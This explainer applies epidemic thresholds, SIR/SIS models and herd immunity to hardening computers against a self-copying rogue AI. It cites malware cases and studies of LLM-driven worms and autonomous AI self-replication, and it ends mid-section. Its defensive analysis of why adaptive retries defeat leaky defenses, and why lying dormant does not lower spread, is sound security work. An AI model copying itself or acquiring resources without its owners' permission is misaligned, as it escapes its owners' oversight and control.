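# Epidemic thresholds and herd immunity as models for hardening computers and institutions against a self-spreading AI

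## How an outbreak grows or dies out

An epidemic threshold is the point at which each case of an infection causes, on average, exactly one new case. The infection dies out below that point and can spread through a large part of the population above it. Vaccinating enough people can push a disease below the threshold, which also protects those who are unvaccinated. Epidemiologists call this protection herd immunity. Researchers have applied the same mathematics to computer viruses since at least 1991. It also bears on the newer question of whether, if an artificial intelligence (AI) system can copy itself from computer to computer, people could protect enough computers for the copies to die out.

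Self-copying AI already exists in the laboratory. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, describe a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human help) that ran on a language model and spread across a closed test network. Human researchers launched that worm. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) treats such deliberate launches separately from replication by an AI agent acting on its own initiative. Rogue AI here means an AI system that runs, acquires resources and copies itself without its owners' permission. Who released the first copy matters for law and prevention, but it does not enter the equations of spread, which depend on what an infected machine does to other machines and for how long.

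### From people to computers

A child with chickenpox may go to school for a day or two before the spots appear. Some classmates catch the virus from her, while others have protection from the vaccine or an earlier infection. Each child is a host, a unit that the infection can take over. About a week later she no longer infects anyone. Epidemiologists call this removal, a term that covers recovery, isolation and death because each ends a host's part in the spread. Hosts, infection, protection and removal all have counterparts on computers.

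| Term | Chickenpox | A self-copying AI |
|---|---|---|
| Host | A child | A computer |
| Contact | Time in the same classroom | An attempt to log in or to exploit a software flaw |
| Infection | The virus multiplies in the child | A copy takes over the computer |
| Protection | Vaccine | Hardening, such as a repaired flaw or a strong password |
| Removal | Recovery, or staying at home | Cleaning, isolation or shutdown |

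Researchers have applied epidemic models to computers for decades. In *Computer Viruses*, White, Kephart and Chess (1995) drew on six years of infection records from several hundred thousand PCs. They gave each virus a birth rate, the chance per day that an infected machine infects another, and a death rate, the chance per day that somebody finds and removes the virus. *Resilience of Networks to Spreading Computer Viruses* (2024) treats antivirus software as the vaccine.

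The table doesn't show that the two kinds of infection end differently. A child's immune system ends the infection without outside help. A computer has nothing equivalent, so a copy of an AI stays until someone finds it, the machine breaks, or the owner wipes the machine for some other reason. The infectious period, the average time an infected host goes on infecting others, therefore depends mostly on biology for chickenpox and largely on how quickly defenders work for computers.

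### The threshold, step by step

Suppose that an infected computer tries to break into 10 others a day, that an attempt on an unprotected computer succeeds 2 percent of the time, and that 10 days pass on average before someone cleans the infected machine. It then causes 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 infections a day, and 0.2 × 10 = 2 over its infectious period. This 2 is the basic reproduction number, R0: the mean number of new infections that one infected host causes when no host has protection. Write β for the infection rate (0.2 a day) and γ for the removal rate (0.1 a day, which makes the infectious period 1/γ, or 10 days). Then

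R0 = β × 1/γ = β/γ

Now let only a share S of the computers be susceptible, which means that the infection can still take them over. The infected computer makes as many attempts as before, but only the share S of them reaches a target that can fall. The mean number of new infections is now the effective reproduction number, R:

R = R0 × S

An infection grows only while R, the product of R0 and the susceptible fraction S, exceeds 1. If R0 is 2 and 60 percent of computers are susceptible, R is 1.2, and 100 cases grow to about 620 by the tenth round of infection. If 40 percent are susceptible, R is 0.8, and 100 cases lead to 80, then 64, and about 11 in the tenth round.

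Hardening reduces S. If it protects perfectly and covers a share v of the hosts before the outbreak, R starts at R0 × (1 − v). R0 stays the same because it is defined for a population with no protection. Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) point out in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* that vaccination campaigns bring R below 1, not R0 as is commonly stated. Faster cleaning, however, lowers R0 itself. If defenders in the example found infected machines after 5 days instead of 10, R0 would fall from 2 to 1 without any hardening.

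Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*, built a theory of whole epidemics on this kind of reasoning. Its simplest case is now the SIR model, after its three groups: susceptible, infected and removed. Let S, I and Z be the shares of the population in each group. (Textbooks usually write R for the removed share; Z keeps it apart from the reproduction number.) The model consists of three equations for how fast each share changes:

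dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dZ/dt = γI

The term βSI is the flow of new infections. A share I of the population is infected, each infected host attempts to pass on the infection at rate β, and a share S of those attempts reach a susceptible host. The term γI is the flow of removals. Factoring I out of the second equation gives dI/dt = (βS − γ)I, so the infected share grows only when βS is larger than γ. Dividing by γ gives R0 × S > 1, the same condition as in the counting argument.

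Kermack and McKendrick stated their threshold as a population density and had no symbol for R0. George MacDonald brought R0 into epidemiology in the 1950s. According to MathWorld's *Kermack-McKendrick Model*, the 1927 model was neglected for decades until Anderson and May revived it in 1979.

### Where an SIR outbreak stops

In 1927 Kermack and McKendrick showed that an epidemic can end before it runs out of susceptible people and without the germ growing weaker, which were the two common explanations at the time. The susceptible fraction, S, falls as the outbreak runs. Once S drops below 1/R0, an infected host is more likely to leave the infected group than to infect another host, and the number of cases starts to shrink while many susceptible hosts remain. Kermack and McKendrick compared the resulting curve with weekly plague deaths in Bombay in 1905 and 1906 and found rough agreement.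 They warned against deducing the actual rates from the fit, since plague reaches people through rats and fleas and none of the model's assumptions strictly held.

The share of hosts that the infection reaches by the end follows from a short argument, which *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* sets out. Call that share A. Each infected host sends out R0 transmissions on average, so the average host in the population receives R0 × A of them. If they land at random in a large population, the chance that a particular host receives none is e^(−R0·A), where e is about 2.718. The hosts that receive none are the ones that escape infection, and their share is 1 − A. Hence

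A = 1 − e^(−R0·A)

The equation can't be solved for A in elementary terms, but repeated substitution finds the value. For R0 = 2, putting A = 1 into the right-hand side gives 0.865. Putting 0.865 back in gives 0.823, the next round gives 0.807, and the values settle at 0.797, so about 80 percent of the hosts catch the infection. A = 0 also solves the equation and corresponds to an outbreak that fails to take off. *Bounds on R0 and final epidemic size* (2026) notes that there is also a positive solution when R0 is above 1.

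The 80 percent is well above the share that must be infected before the outbreak starts to shrink. With R0 = 2, the number of infected hosts peaks when half the population is still susceptible. Hosts infected at that point go on to infect others, though fewer than one each on average, and about 30 percent more of the population is infected before the outbreak ends. Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2023) call this the overshoot in *Fundamental bound on epidemic overshoot in the SIR model* and prove that in the basic model it never exceeds 29.8 percent, a maximum it reaches at an R0 of about 2.15. Hardening half the hosts in advance would have prevented the outbreak from growing at all, so far fewer hosts need to be hardened beforehand than are infected when immunity comes only from infection.

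Nguyen and colleagues also checked the overshoot against the first wave of COVID-19 in Manaus, Brazil, where R0 was about 2.3. The model gives an overshoot of 29 percent, close to the 30 percent in the antibody data. This match is weaker support than it looks, because the model greatly overestimates infections before the peak. It puts 57 percent of the population among the infected by the peak and 86 percent by the end, while the figures for Manaus were 36 and 66 percent.

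Close to the threshold, small changes have large effects. An outbreak fades at an R0 of 0.95 but can reach 18 percent of the population at 1.1. If an attack is exactly at the threshold, raising its success rate from 2.0 to 2.2 percent per attempt would bring its R0 to 1.1. Kermack and McKendrick thought this sensitivity might explain why large epidemics seem to break out from very little cause.

### Machines that catch the infection twice

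In the SIR model, a host can catch the infection only once. That fits a computer whose owner removes the intruder and repairs the flaw that let it in, but many owners only remove the intruder. In 2016 the malware Mirai took over home routers, cameras and video recorders by trying a list of 62 default usernames and passwords. It was stored in the device's working memory, so a reboot erased it. But *Heightened DDoS Threat Posed by Mirai and Other Botnets*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warned that a device with its old password could quickly be reinfected, and Krebs on Security (2016) reported that this took minutes. If an owner reboots a camera once a week and Mirai reinfects it within ten minutes, the camera is infected 99.9 percent of the time.

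For such machines the right description is the SIS model, in which a cleaned host goes straight back to being susceptible. There is no removed group, so S is simply 1 − I, and one equation is enough:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I) − γI

New infections and cleanings balance when β(1 − I) = γ, which gives the steady level

I = 1 − γ/β = 1 − 1/R0

In both the SIR and SIS models, the infection disappears if R0 is below 1. With R0 = 2, an SIR outbreak infects 80 percent of the hosts and then ends, while an SIS outbreak settles at a steady level with half of the hosts infected at any moment. It stays at that level as long as the rates don't change, however many machines their owners have already wiped. Wiping machines without repairing them can end an SIS outbreak only if owners wipe them faster than the infection spreads (γ larger than β).

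Virus records from the early 1990s show the plateaus that the SIS model predicts. White and colleagues tracked the Form virus, which spread on floppy disks, as it climbed through 1992 and 1993 and leveled off by the end of 1994. The height of the plateaus is harder to explain with the formula. Even the most common viruses infected only a small percentage of computers, and a steady level of 1 percent requires an R0 of 1.01. Several unrelated viruses would be unlikely to all have an R0 that close to 1. One explanation is that computers do not mix at random, and a network with a few very well-connected machines can sustain an infection at a low level.

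SIR describes a fast worm on a local network better than SIS does, though neither describes it well. In *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (2022), Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues fitted the models to records of WannaCry, a 2017 worm that encrypted files for ransom, spreading among 51 virtual machines in 15 runs with different scanning speeds. SIR fitted better than SIS in 13 of the runs. A model with an added dormant state, in which an infected machine pauses and later resumes its attacks, fitted best in 14. The pauses slow the outbreak but leave R0 at β/γ, because in this model pausing does not reduce the total time an infected machine spends attacking. An AI that lay quiet between attacks would therefore not reduce its own R0, unless defenders found it during a pause.

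### What R0 belongs to

R0 is the number of new cases each case causes. It has no unit of time, so it doesn't show how fast an outbreak grows. In the SIS model with the example's rates, 0.2 infections a day and 10 days to removal, an infection that starts in one computer in 10,000 takes about 85 days to reach a quarter of all computers. If those rates were in hours instead of days, R0 would still be 2, but the same growth would take three and a half days. Defenders who need a week to notice an outbreak would notice the first one long before it reached a quarter of computers, and the second only afterward.

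A disease's R0 varies with where and when people catch it. Delamater and colleagues cite a review that found feasible values for measles from 3.7 to 203.3. Contact rates vary with crowding and custom, and the infectious period can vary too. *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19* cites Anderson and May's remark that isolating infected children effectively shortens this period.

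Computer viruses illustrate this better than measles does, because the code of a virus can stay the same while the machines around it change. White and colleagues followed three that faded:

- Brain spread when people started a PC from an infected floppy disk. Hard disks made that habit rare, and Brain lost most of its contacts.
- Stoned could pass only through 5.25-inch disks in a PC's first drive. As 3.5-inch drives replaced them, it ran out of susceptible hosts.
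- Jerusalem infected program files, and Windows often refused to start on a machine that carried a virus of this type. Users had to get rid of it before they could work again, so its infectious period collapsed.

None of these changes was a security measure. White and colleagues concluded that antivirus software, which they made themselves, had reduced the size of outbreaks inside well-run organizations but did not account for the worldwide shifts. The finding comes from an era of floppy disks and viruses that took months or years to spread, so it can't safely be applied to attacks that travel by network. But it does mean that a figure for "the R0 of a rogue AI" is incomplete without the machines, defenses and year it refers to.

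### The assumptions

Both models, in the form given above, assume that every host is equally likely to contact every other. Chernikova and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable within a single subnet, a small section of a network where each machine can scan all the others, but wrong for the internet at large. The equations also use averages and leave out chance, which determines whether an outbreak grows or dies out when only a handful of machines are infected.

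A second assumption, that all hosts are alike, can fail even in a laboratory. The WannaCry machines all ran a version of Windows with the flaw that the worm exploits, yet in each run the worm infected only 14 to 29 percent of the addresses it contacted. Chernikova and colleagues suspect that some machines were unintentionally immune. Hosts differ even more for an AI, because a vulnerable computer may be unable to run the model if it lacks a powerful graphics processor.

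Finally, the rates β and γ in the model stay fixed throughout the outbreak. Kermack and McKendrick's general theory let infectivity and removal change during a person's illness, but in the same way for everyone, and it doesn't account for a germ that adapts after a failed infection. The worm that Guan and colleagues describe writes attacks for each target as it spreads and can revise them after a failure, so a machine that withstands one attack may not be protected against the next.

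## What share must be immunized

Perfect hardening of a share v of the hosts brings R down to R0 × (1 − v). Setting this equal to 1 and solving for v gives the herd immunity threshold:

v = 1 − 1/R0

The share of hosts that must be immune is 1 − 1/R0, so with an R0 of 4, it is three of every four. Each case would otherwise infect four others on average, and immunity prevents three of those infections. Fine, Eames and Heymann, in *Herd Immunity* (2011), trace the formula to papers by Smith in 1970 and Dietz in 1975. It holds if people mix at random and immunity is randomly distributed among them.

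| R0 | Coverage needed | Hosts that can stay unprotected | R if coverage is one percentage point short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 in 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 80% | 1 in 5 | 1.05 |
| 15 | 93.3% | 1 in 15 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 99% | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| 300 | 99.7% | 1 in 300 | 4 |

Measles, with an R0 that epidemiologists usually put between 12 and 18, is near the middle of the table. Software could reach the bottom rows. A worm would have an R0 of 300 if each infected machine infected ten others a day for 30 days. Falling one percentage point short of the immunization threshold would then raise R from 1 to 4.

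Removing infections faster reduces the share of machines that defenders must harden. If they removed the same worm after 12 hours instead of 30 days, its R0 would be 5 and the required coverage would drop from 99.7 to 80 percent. Modest improvements help much less. Removal after 15 days would halve R0 to 150, but defenders would still have to harden 99.3 percent of machines.

### Why unprotected hosts become safer

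At the threshold, hosts that are not immune are still fairly safe, because an infection has to reach them through other hosts, and most of the chains that would have led to them end early at an immune one. Epidemiologists call this indirect protection.

Immunization starts to protect unimmunized hosts before coverage reaches the threshold. For an infection with an R0 of 5, the SIR model's final-size equation gives an unprotected host a 99 percent chance of infection during the outbreak if no hosts are immune. The chance falls to 80 percent when 60 percent of hosts are immune and to 37 percent when 75 percent are. At 80 percent coverage, a large outbreak can no longer develop, and the risk to the remaining hosts is close to zero.

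Vaccination programs have protected people outside the vaccinated groups on a large scale. Fine and colleagues report that vaccines against pneumococcal and Haemophilus bacteria stop people from carrying the bacteria in the nose as well as from falling ill. In some populations, one-third to two-thirds of the total fall in disease occurred among people too old to have received the vaccine. In Japan, vaccinating schoolchildren against influenza reduced illness and death among the elderly.

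Fine and colleagues point out that a vaccine that prevented illness without affecting infection or infectiousness would produce no herd immunity. Computer backups are similar. They let a company restore files that an intruder has destroyed, but the infected machine goes on attacking others until someone cleans it. A firewall that blocks outgoing attacks does the opposite, protecting other machines but not the one behind it. Researchers have worked on malaria vaccines that would likewise give the vaccinated person no direct benefit but would stop the parasite from developing in the mosquito.

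Indirect protection leaves the hosts that benefit from it fully susceptible, and their number can grow unnoticed while the infection is rare. Fine and colleagues cite measles and mumps outbreaks among university students who had missed vaccination as children and then escaped infection because those around them were immune. High coverage also weakens each person's reason to get vaccinated, since the chance of exposure is small. The owner of an old server surrounded by well-kept machines similarly has less reason to secure it.

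### When the protection is imperfect

Most protection fails some of the time. Let E be the efficacy, the fraction by which hardening reduces a host's chance of infection. Coverage v then removes only E × v of the susceptibility in the population, so R = R0 × (1 − E × v), and the coverage needed becomes

v = (1 − 1/R0)/E

For an R0 of 5 and an efficacy of 90 percent, the required share is 0.8/0.9, or 88.9 percent of hosts. With an efficacy of 75 percent it is 0.8/0.75, or 106.7 percent, which is impossible. Even if defenders hardened every host, R would be 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 and the infection could still spread. They would need either a better form of hardening or a lower R0. Finding and cleaning infected machines in four-fifths of the original time would lower R0 to 4, which would bring R down to 1 if every machine were also hardened.

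The efficacy must therefore be at least 1 − 1/R0, whatever the coverage. Against an R0 of 100, a defense that fails 2 percent of the time can't stop the spread even if every host has it. Health authorities faced a similar problem with polio in India, where the standard oral vaccine gave little protection per course. They switched to a vaccine against a single type of the virus and gave some children up to 20 doses.

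Measles in the United States provides a rough test of the formula. According to Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026), two doses of the vaccine are about 97 percent protective, and the share of kindergartners vaccinated fell from 95.2 percent in 2019–2020 to 92.4 percent in 2025–2026. At that level of protection and an R0 of 15, the required coverage is 96.2 percent. If the whole population had the kindergartners' coverage, R would have risen from about 1.15 to about 1.6. The US recorded more than 5,400 cases in 2026, and in November it lost the measles-elimination status it had held for 26 years, as PBS News' *Can the U.S. regain its measles elimination status?* (2026) reported.

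The change is in the direction the formula predicts, but the formula also puts R above 1 in 2019–2020, when the country still had its elimination status. The estimate is rough because kindergartners are only a small part of the population, R0 is uncertain, and unvaccinated children are not scattered at random. An error of a few tenths in R can put a country on the wrong side of the threshold.

### All-or-nothing and leaky protection

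A vaccine efficacy of 90 percent can describe two different situations. In what epidemiologists call all-or-nothing protection, 90 percent of vaccinated people are completely immune and the other 10 percent have no protection. With leaky protection, every vaccinated person remains susceptible, but each exposure is 90 percent less likely to infect them.

All-or-nothing and leaky vaccines with the same efficacy require the same coverage. Early in an outbreak in a large, well-mixed population, hardly anyone is exposed twice, so it doesn't matter whether a vaccinated person is fully immune or the vaccine just happened to block that one exposure. If the outbreak grows anyway, the results differ. Lee, Nande and colleagues (2025), in *Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics*, simulated an infection with an R0 of 2.5 after half the population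 had received a vaccine with 60 percent efficacy. By the end, 50 percent of the population had been infected if the vaccine was all-or-nothing, and 63 percent if it was leaky, compared with about 90 percent without a vaccine.

The final-size equation, with A again as the share that catches the infection, reproduces both numbers. An all-or-nothing vaccine makes 30 percent of the population immune (60 percent of half), and the remaining 70 percent have ordinary susceptibility:

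A = 0.7 × (1 − e^(−2.5·A))

For a leaky vaccine the unvaccinated half faces the full force of infection and the vaccinated half faces 40 percent of it, in line with the general formula in *Quantifying indirect and direct vaccination effects arising in the SIR model*:

A = 0.5 × (1 − e^(−2.5·A)) + 0.5 × (1 − e^(−A))

The solutions are 0.50 and 0.63. Most of the gap comes from vaccinated people, of whom 29 percent catch the infection in the all-or-nothing case and 47 percent in the leaky one. With all-or-nothing protection, only 40 percent of vaccinated people can ever be infected, whereas leaky protection fails for everyone given enough exposures.

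Lee and colleagues found that the kind of protection mattered most at high R0 and at efficacies near 50 percent, where it changed the reduction in the outbreak by up to about 30 percentage points. It made no visible difference when vaccination controlled the outbreak quickly, as in a scenario they based on Israel's 2020–2021 campaign.

### What retries do to a leaky defense

A person who catches measles doesn't pick out a vaccinated neighbor and cough on him until he falls ill. An attacking program can keep trying the same machine. If a defense stops 90 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent of each other, the chance that a host survives n of them is 0.9 multiplied by itself n times:

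| Attempts on each host | Hosts still standing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 44 | 1% |

To keep 90 percent of hosts uninfected after ten attempts per host, a defense would have to stop about 99 percent of the attempts. With 1,000 attempts per host, it could let through only about one in 9,500.

Retries of this kind change the threshold as well as the size of the outbreak. Suppose an infected machine has time to attack five others and always infects an unprotected target, so R0 is 5. Defenders then give every machine the leaky 90 percent defense. If the attacker tries each target once, R is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 and the infection dies out. If it tries each target ten times, each is infected with a probability of 65 percent and R is about 3.3. An all-or-nothing defense that made 90 percent of the machines immune would hold R at 0.5 in both cases. Leaky and all-or-nothing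 protection therefore need the same coverage only when nearly every attempt reaches a new host, and a persistent attacker tries the same hosts repeatedly.

The efficacy E in the coverage formula must therefore cover everything an attacker does to a host during the infectious period. A simple test of a defense would measure its efficacy against single attempts, and that figure can be far too high. Edlefsen (2014) makes a similar point about vaccine trials in *Leaky Vaccines Protect Highly Exposed Recipients at a Lower Rate*. A leaky vaccine protects people with many exposures less than people with few, so its measured efficacy depends on who took part in the trial.

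The calculation assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success. If an attack failed because the flaw no longer exists, repeating it achieves nothing. Retries are dangerous when the outcome depends on chance or when the attacker changes something between attempts.

### Patches, firewalls and passwords

A patch, the software update that repairs a flaw, comes close to all-or-nothing protection. A machine either has the flaw or doesn't, so retrying the same exploit makes no difference. But a patch works only against its own flaw. Suppose that 90 percent of machines have the patch for any given flaw, that the attacker knows ten flaws, and that missing one patch doesn't change a machine's chance of missing another. Then only about 35 percent of machines have all ten patches. For the attacker, trying ten flaws against an all-or-nothing defense gives the same result as trying ten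 times against a leaky one. In practice, missing patches are unlikely to be independent, since some owners install every update and others install none. That would leave more than 35 percent of machines fully patched and concentrate the missing patches on the rest.

A firewall rule that closes a port, one of the numbered channels through which a machine accepts connections, stops all attacks that use that port but none that arrive through an open one, such as an email attachment. Some firewalls also inspect traffic on open ports and block what looks suspicious. That protection is leaky, because an attacker can rewrite the attack until one version passes.

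Passwords are leaky against guessing. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so 1,000 different guesses will open about one device in ten if the owners chose their codes at random. If a device locks for good after ten wrong codes, an attacker has only a one in a thousand chance of opening it. Long random passwords are in practice all-or-nothing, because no attacker can make enough guesses to matter. Almost any password is also all-or-nothing against an attacker with a fixed list, such as the Mirai malware. A device whose login wasn't on Mirai's list was immune to that method no matter how often Mirai attacked it.

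The same defense can thus be all-or-nothing against one attacker and leaky against another, depending on how many different attacks each can try. An AI that revises its attacks after a failure is therefore harder to defend against than a worm with a fixed program, even if both have the same success rate on the first attempt.

### Clusters of unprotected hosts

The formula 1 − 1/R0 assumes that an infected host meets unprotected hosts in proportion to their share of the population. Parents who refuse vaccines often live near each other and send their children to the same schools, so an unvaccinated child meets more unvaccinated children than the average suggests. Truelove, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the impact of spatial clustering of susceptibility for measles elimination*, correct for this with a factor φ (phi), which measures how much likelier than average it is that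 a contact of an unvaccinated person is also unvaccinated:

R = R0 × (1 − v) × φ

v = 1 − 1/(R0 × φ)

φ is 1 without clustering and 1.71 in the most clustered case calculated with contact data from southern China. For measles, with R0 at 15, this increase raises the immunization threshold from 93.3 to 96.1 percent. At 95 percent coverage, it lifts R from 0.75, safely below 1, to 1.29, clearly above it. In simulated populations of 100,000 people at that coverage, a single imported case practically never started an outbreak without clustering but did so 23 percent of the time with strong clustering.

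Clustering raises the threshold by more percentage points for less contagious diseases. Truelove and colleagues put the threshold for polio (R0 of 6) at 83 percent without clustering and 91 percent with it, and for cholera (R0 of 2.6) at 62 and 81 percent.

Clustering does limit how far an outbreak spreads. When R was 2, outbreaks in the spatial simulations reached about 51 percent of susceptible people, compared with 82 percent under random mixing. A measles outbreak at a religious youth camp in Japan in the winter of 2018–2019 was an extreme example of this pattern. *A susceptible cluster in a religious camp allowed 2018–2019 measles outbreak* puts R at around 30 during the camp, whose organizers discouraged vaccination, and below 1 soon afterward. Of the 28 people infected there, 23 were unvaccinated and five had received one dose.

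Averages over large areas hide such clusters. Gaines County in Texas, the center of a large measles outbreak in 2025, had 82 percent coverage overall, but CIDRAP's *State, county MMR vaccination data mask wide disparities in school uptake* reports rates as low as 46 percent in individual schools. With an R0 of 15 and a vaccine that is 97 percent protective, R would be about 3 for the county and 8 for such a school. Gavi's *Why high vaccination coverage doesn't always mean low measles risk* (2026) describes how Ana Bento, a disease ecologist at Cornell University, and her colleagues compiled records from more than 50,000 US schools. They estimated that the average potential for spread at school level had passed the epidemic threshold by 2022–2023, which the same records didn't show when grouped by county.

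Computers probably cluster at least as strongly. One IT department usually decides which updates a whole organization installs, so a machine with an unrepaired flaw tends to share its network with others that have the same flaw. This clustering would matter most for an attack that moved through the local network, where it would find many of those machines. If an attack instead picked addresses at random from the whole internet, contacts wouldn't depend on distance, so φ would return to 1 and the attack would face only the average level of protection.

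For these reasons Fine and colleagues tell managers of vaccination programs to be wary of target thresholds. They advise aiming for 100 percent, even though nobody achieves it, in the hope of passing whatever the real threshold is.

### Unequal contact rates

When some people meet many more others than average, R0 rises because the best-connected groups dominate transmission, so random vaccination has to cover a larger share of the population. But for a given R0, this variation in contacts lowers the share of people who have to be infected before natural spread stops.

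Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020), in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*, calculated the size of the second effect for COVID-19. They divided a population into six age groups, with contact rates from a survey, and each age group into three levels of activity. Half the people had normal activity, a quarter had half as many contacts and a quarter had twice as many. They let an epidemic run to its end under restrictions that cut all contacts by the same proportion, then lifted the restrictions and checked whether a second epidemic could start. The smallest first epidemic that prevented a second one gave the level of infection needed for herd immunity. The results for an R0 of 2.5 were:

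| Population | Share infected before herd immunity |
|---|---|
| Everyone alike | 60.0% |
| Age groups only | 55.8% |
| Activity levels only | 46.3% |
| Both | 43.0% |

The infection reaches the most active people first. Among those aged 20 to 39, it reached 72 percent of the most active and 27 percent of the least active. Immunity was therefore most common where it blocked the most transmission. This may partly explain why the first COVID-19 wave in Manaus peaked with far fewer people infected than the basic model predicts.

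Vaccination at random, by contrast, protects the same share v of every group, active or not, so it multiplies every flow of infection between groups by 1 − v. R is again R0 × (1 − v), and the threshold stays at 60 percent. Vaccinating only 43 percent of people at random would leave R at 2.5 × 0.57, or about 1.4. The same reasoning applies when defenders harden computers without regard to how many others each one can reach.

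Britton and colleagues chose the three activity levels arbitrarily and called the 43 percent an illustration, not an estimate. The figure also depends on restrictions that slow the first epidemic, since an unrestricted one overshoots the threshold, and it assumes that active people stay active. *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic* (Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues, 2021) lets activity vary over time and finds that the immunity which ends an early wave is fragile and temporary. As people's habits change, those who were inactive during the first wave can sustain the next one.

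Defenders can get the benefit of unequal contacts without an epidemic if they know which hosts are most active. Fine and colleagues describe a population in which each high-risk case infects five other high-risk people and each low-risk case infects one low-risk person. R0 is 5, so random vaccination has to cover 80 percent of the population. Vaccinating 80 percent of the high-risk group alone would also keep cases from increasing, and if that group made up a tenth of the population, only 8 percent of the population would need the vaccine.

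## Chance, superspreading and outbreaks below the threshold

An R of 0.8 is an average, so one infected computer may infect nobody and the next may infect seven. The SIR equations leave out these differences. The differences mostly cancel out in a large outbreak, but not when only a few machines are infected, as at the start of an outbreak or in a well-hardened population.

Mathematicians describe this situation with a branching process, in which each case independently causes a random number of new ones, with the same probabilities for every case. Francis Galton studied such a process in the nineteenth century to explain how family names die out. The model assumes that the infection never runs short of susceptible hosts, so it fits small outbreaks and the early stages of large ones.

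### Outbreaks below the threshold

With R below 1 every outbreak ends, but it can infect a number of hosts first. Suppose that one infection arrives from outside the population, which epidemiologists call an introduction. It causes R new cases on average in the first round, R² in the second and R³ in the third. Together with the first case, the mean total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The table applies this to an infection with an R0 of 5, which has a herd immunity threshold of 80 percent. Its last two columns assume Poisson spread, in which all cases are equally infectious and the number of new infections each causes varies only by chance.

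| Coverage | R | Mean outbreak size | Introductions that infect nobody else | Outbreaks that reach 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.2% | 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 7% |
| 82% | 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 2 | 61% | Practically none |

Raising coverage from 80.2 to 82 percent makes the average outbreak ten times smaller. A few large outbreaks account for most of the average. Even with R at 0.99, half of all introductions lead to no more than two cases in total. A defender who had seen only a handful of outbreaks could therefore easily think R was much lower.

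Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith call these self-limiting outbreaks stuttering chains in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution of Stuttering Chains* (2013). They occur when people catch a virus from animals but seldom pass it on, and when travelers bring measles back to a country that has eliminated it. From the sizes of monkeypox outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 1980 and 1984, Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith estimated an R of 0.30. They also calculated that the largest of 100 chains at that R has a 95 percent chance of staying below 17 cases and a 99.9 percent chance of staying below 31. A chain of 31 or more cases would therefore be strong evidence that R had risen. Defenders of computer networks could use a similar cutoff as an alarm if they find most of the infected machines and can tell new introductions from local spread.

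Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi used a branching process in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* to design a defense against worms that try internet addresses at random. If an address leads to a vulnerable machine with probability p, an infected machine that contacts M addresses infects M × p others on average. Limiting every machine to 1/p different addresses therefore keeps R from exceeding 1, even if nobody has detected the worm. The limit applies to the total number of addresses contacted over several weeks, so it works regardless of the worm's speed.

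For Code Red, a worm that infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours in July 2001, the limit is 11,930 addresses. Sellke and colleagues calculated that a limit of 10,000, which makes R about 0.84, would have given a 99 percent chance of keeping the total below 360 machines. Traffic records from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory suggested that such a limit would rarely interfere with normal use. The limit can be this high only because so few random addresses lead to a vulnerable machine. If 2 percent of attempts succeeded, the limit would have to be 50 addresses, which many ordinary machines would exceed.

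### When luck ends an outbreak above the threshold

Miller (2018), in *A primer on the use of probability generating functions*, calls it a common misconception that an epidemic is inevitable when R0 is above 1. The first few cases may happen to infect nobody.

Let q be the probability that an outbreak starting from one case dies out while it is still small. In one of Miller's examples, each case infects either three others or none. If the chance of three is 2/3, R0 is 2. The outbreak dies out if the first case infects nobody, or if it infects three hosts and the chains from all three die out:

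q = 1/3 + 2/3 × q³

Repeated substitution, starting from q = 0, gives 0.333, then 0.358, and settles at 0.366. Each value is also the probability that the outbreak has ended within that number of rounds. Luck therefore usually ends an outbreak in the first round or two or not at all. (q = 1 solves the equation too, but when R0 is above 1 the smaller solution is the right one.)

With Poisson spread the equation becomes

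q = e^(−R0(1−q))

For an R0 of 2, this equation gives a q of about 20 percent. It is the final-size equation from the SIR model with 1 − q in place of A. With Poisson spread, the chance that an outbreak takes off therefore equals the share of hosts it goes on to infect, here about 80 percent.

The SIR model itself implies more variation than that. With its constant removal rate, defenders clean some machines within hours and miss others for weeks, and a machine that stays infected longer infects more of the others. The extinction probability is γ/β, or 1/R0, which is 50 percent for an R0 of 2. The same R0 can therefore give an extinction probability of 20, 37 or 50 percent, depending on how unevenly the cases spread the infection. In a population of equally susceptible hosts, this unevenness has almost no effect on the size of an epidemic that takes off. Miller's simulations gave the same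 final share of infected hosts for different distributions with the same R0.

### Superspreading

Superspreading is when a few cases cause most of the new infections. In *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005) measured it with contact-tracing data from eight diseases that pass directly between people, including SARS, smallpox, measles and monkeypox. In their model, each infected person has an individual reproduction number, the number of others that person would infect on average, and these numbers vary around R0. The number of people each person actually infects also depends on chance.

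The result is a negative binomial distribution with mean R0 and dispersion parameter k. A smaller k means more uneven spread. A k of 1 gives the same extinction probability as the SIR model, and a very large k gives Poisson spread. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues found strongly uneven spread in several of the diseases they studied. For SARS in Singapore, they estimated k at 0.16, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.64.

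The extinction probability now solves

q = (1 + R0(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

For an R0 of 3 the results are:

| Spread | Cases that infect nobody | Outbreaks that die out early |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 5% | 6% |
| k = 1 | 25% | 33% |
| k = 0.16 | 62% | 76% |

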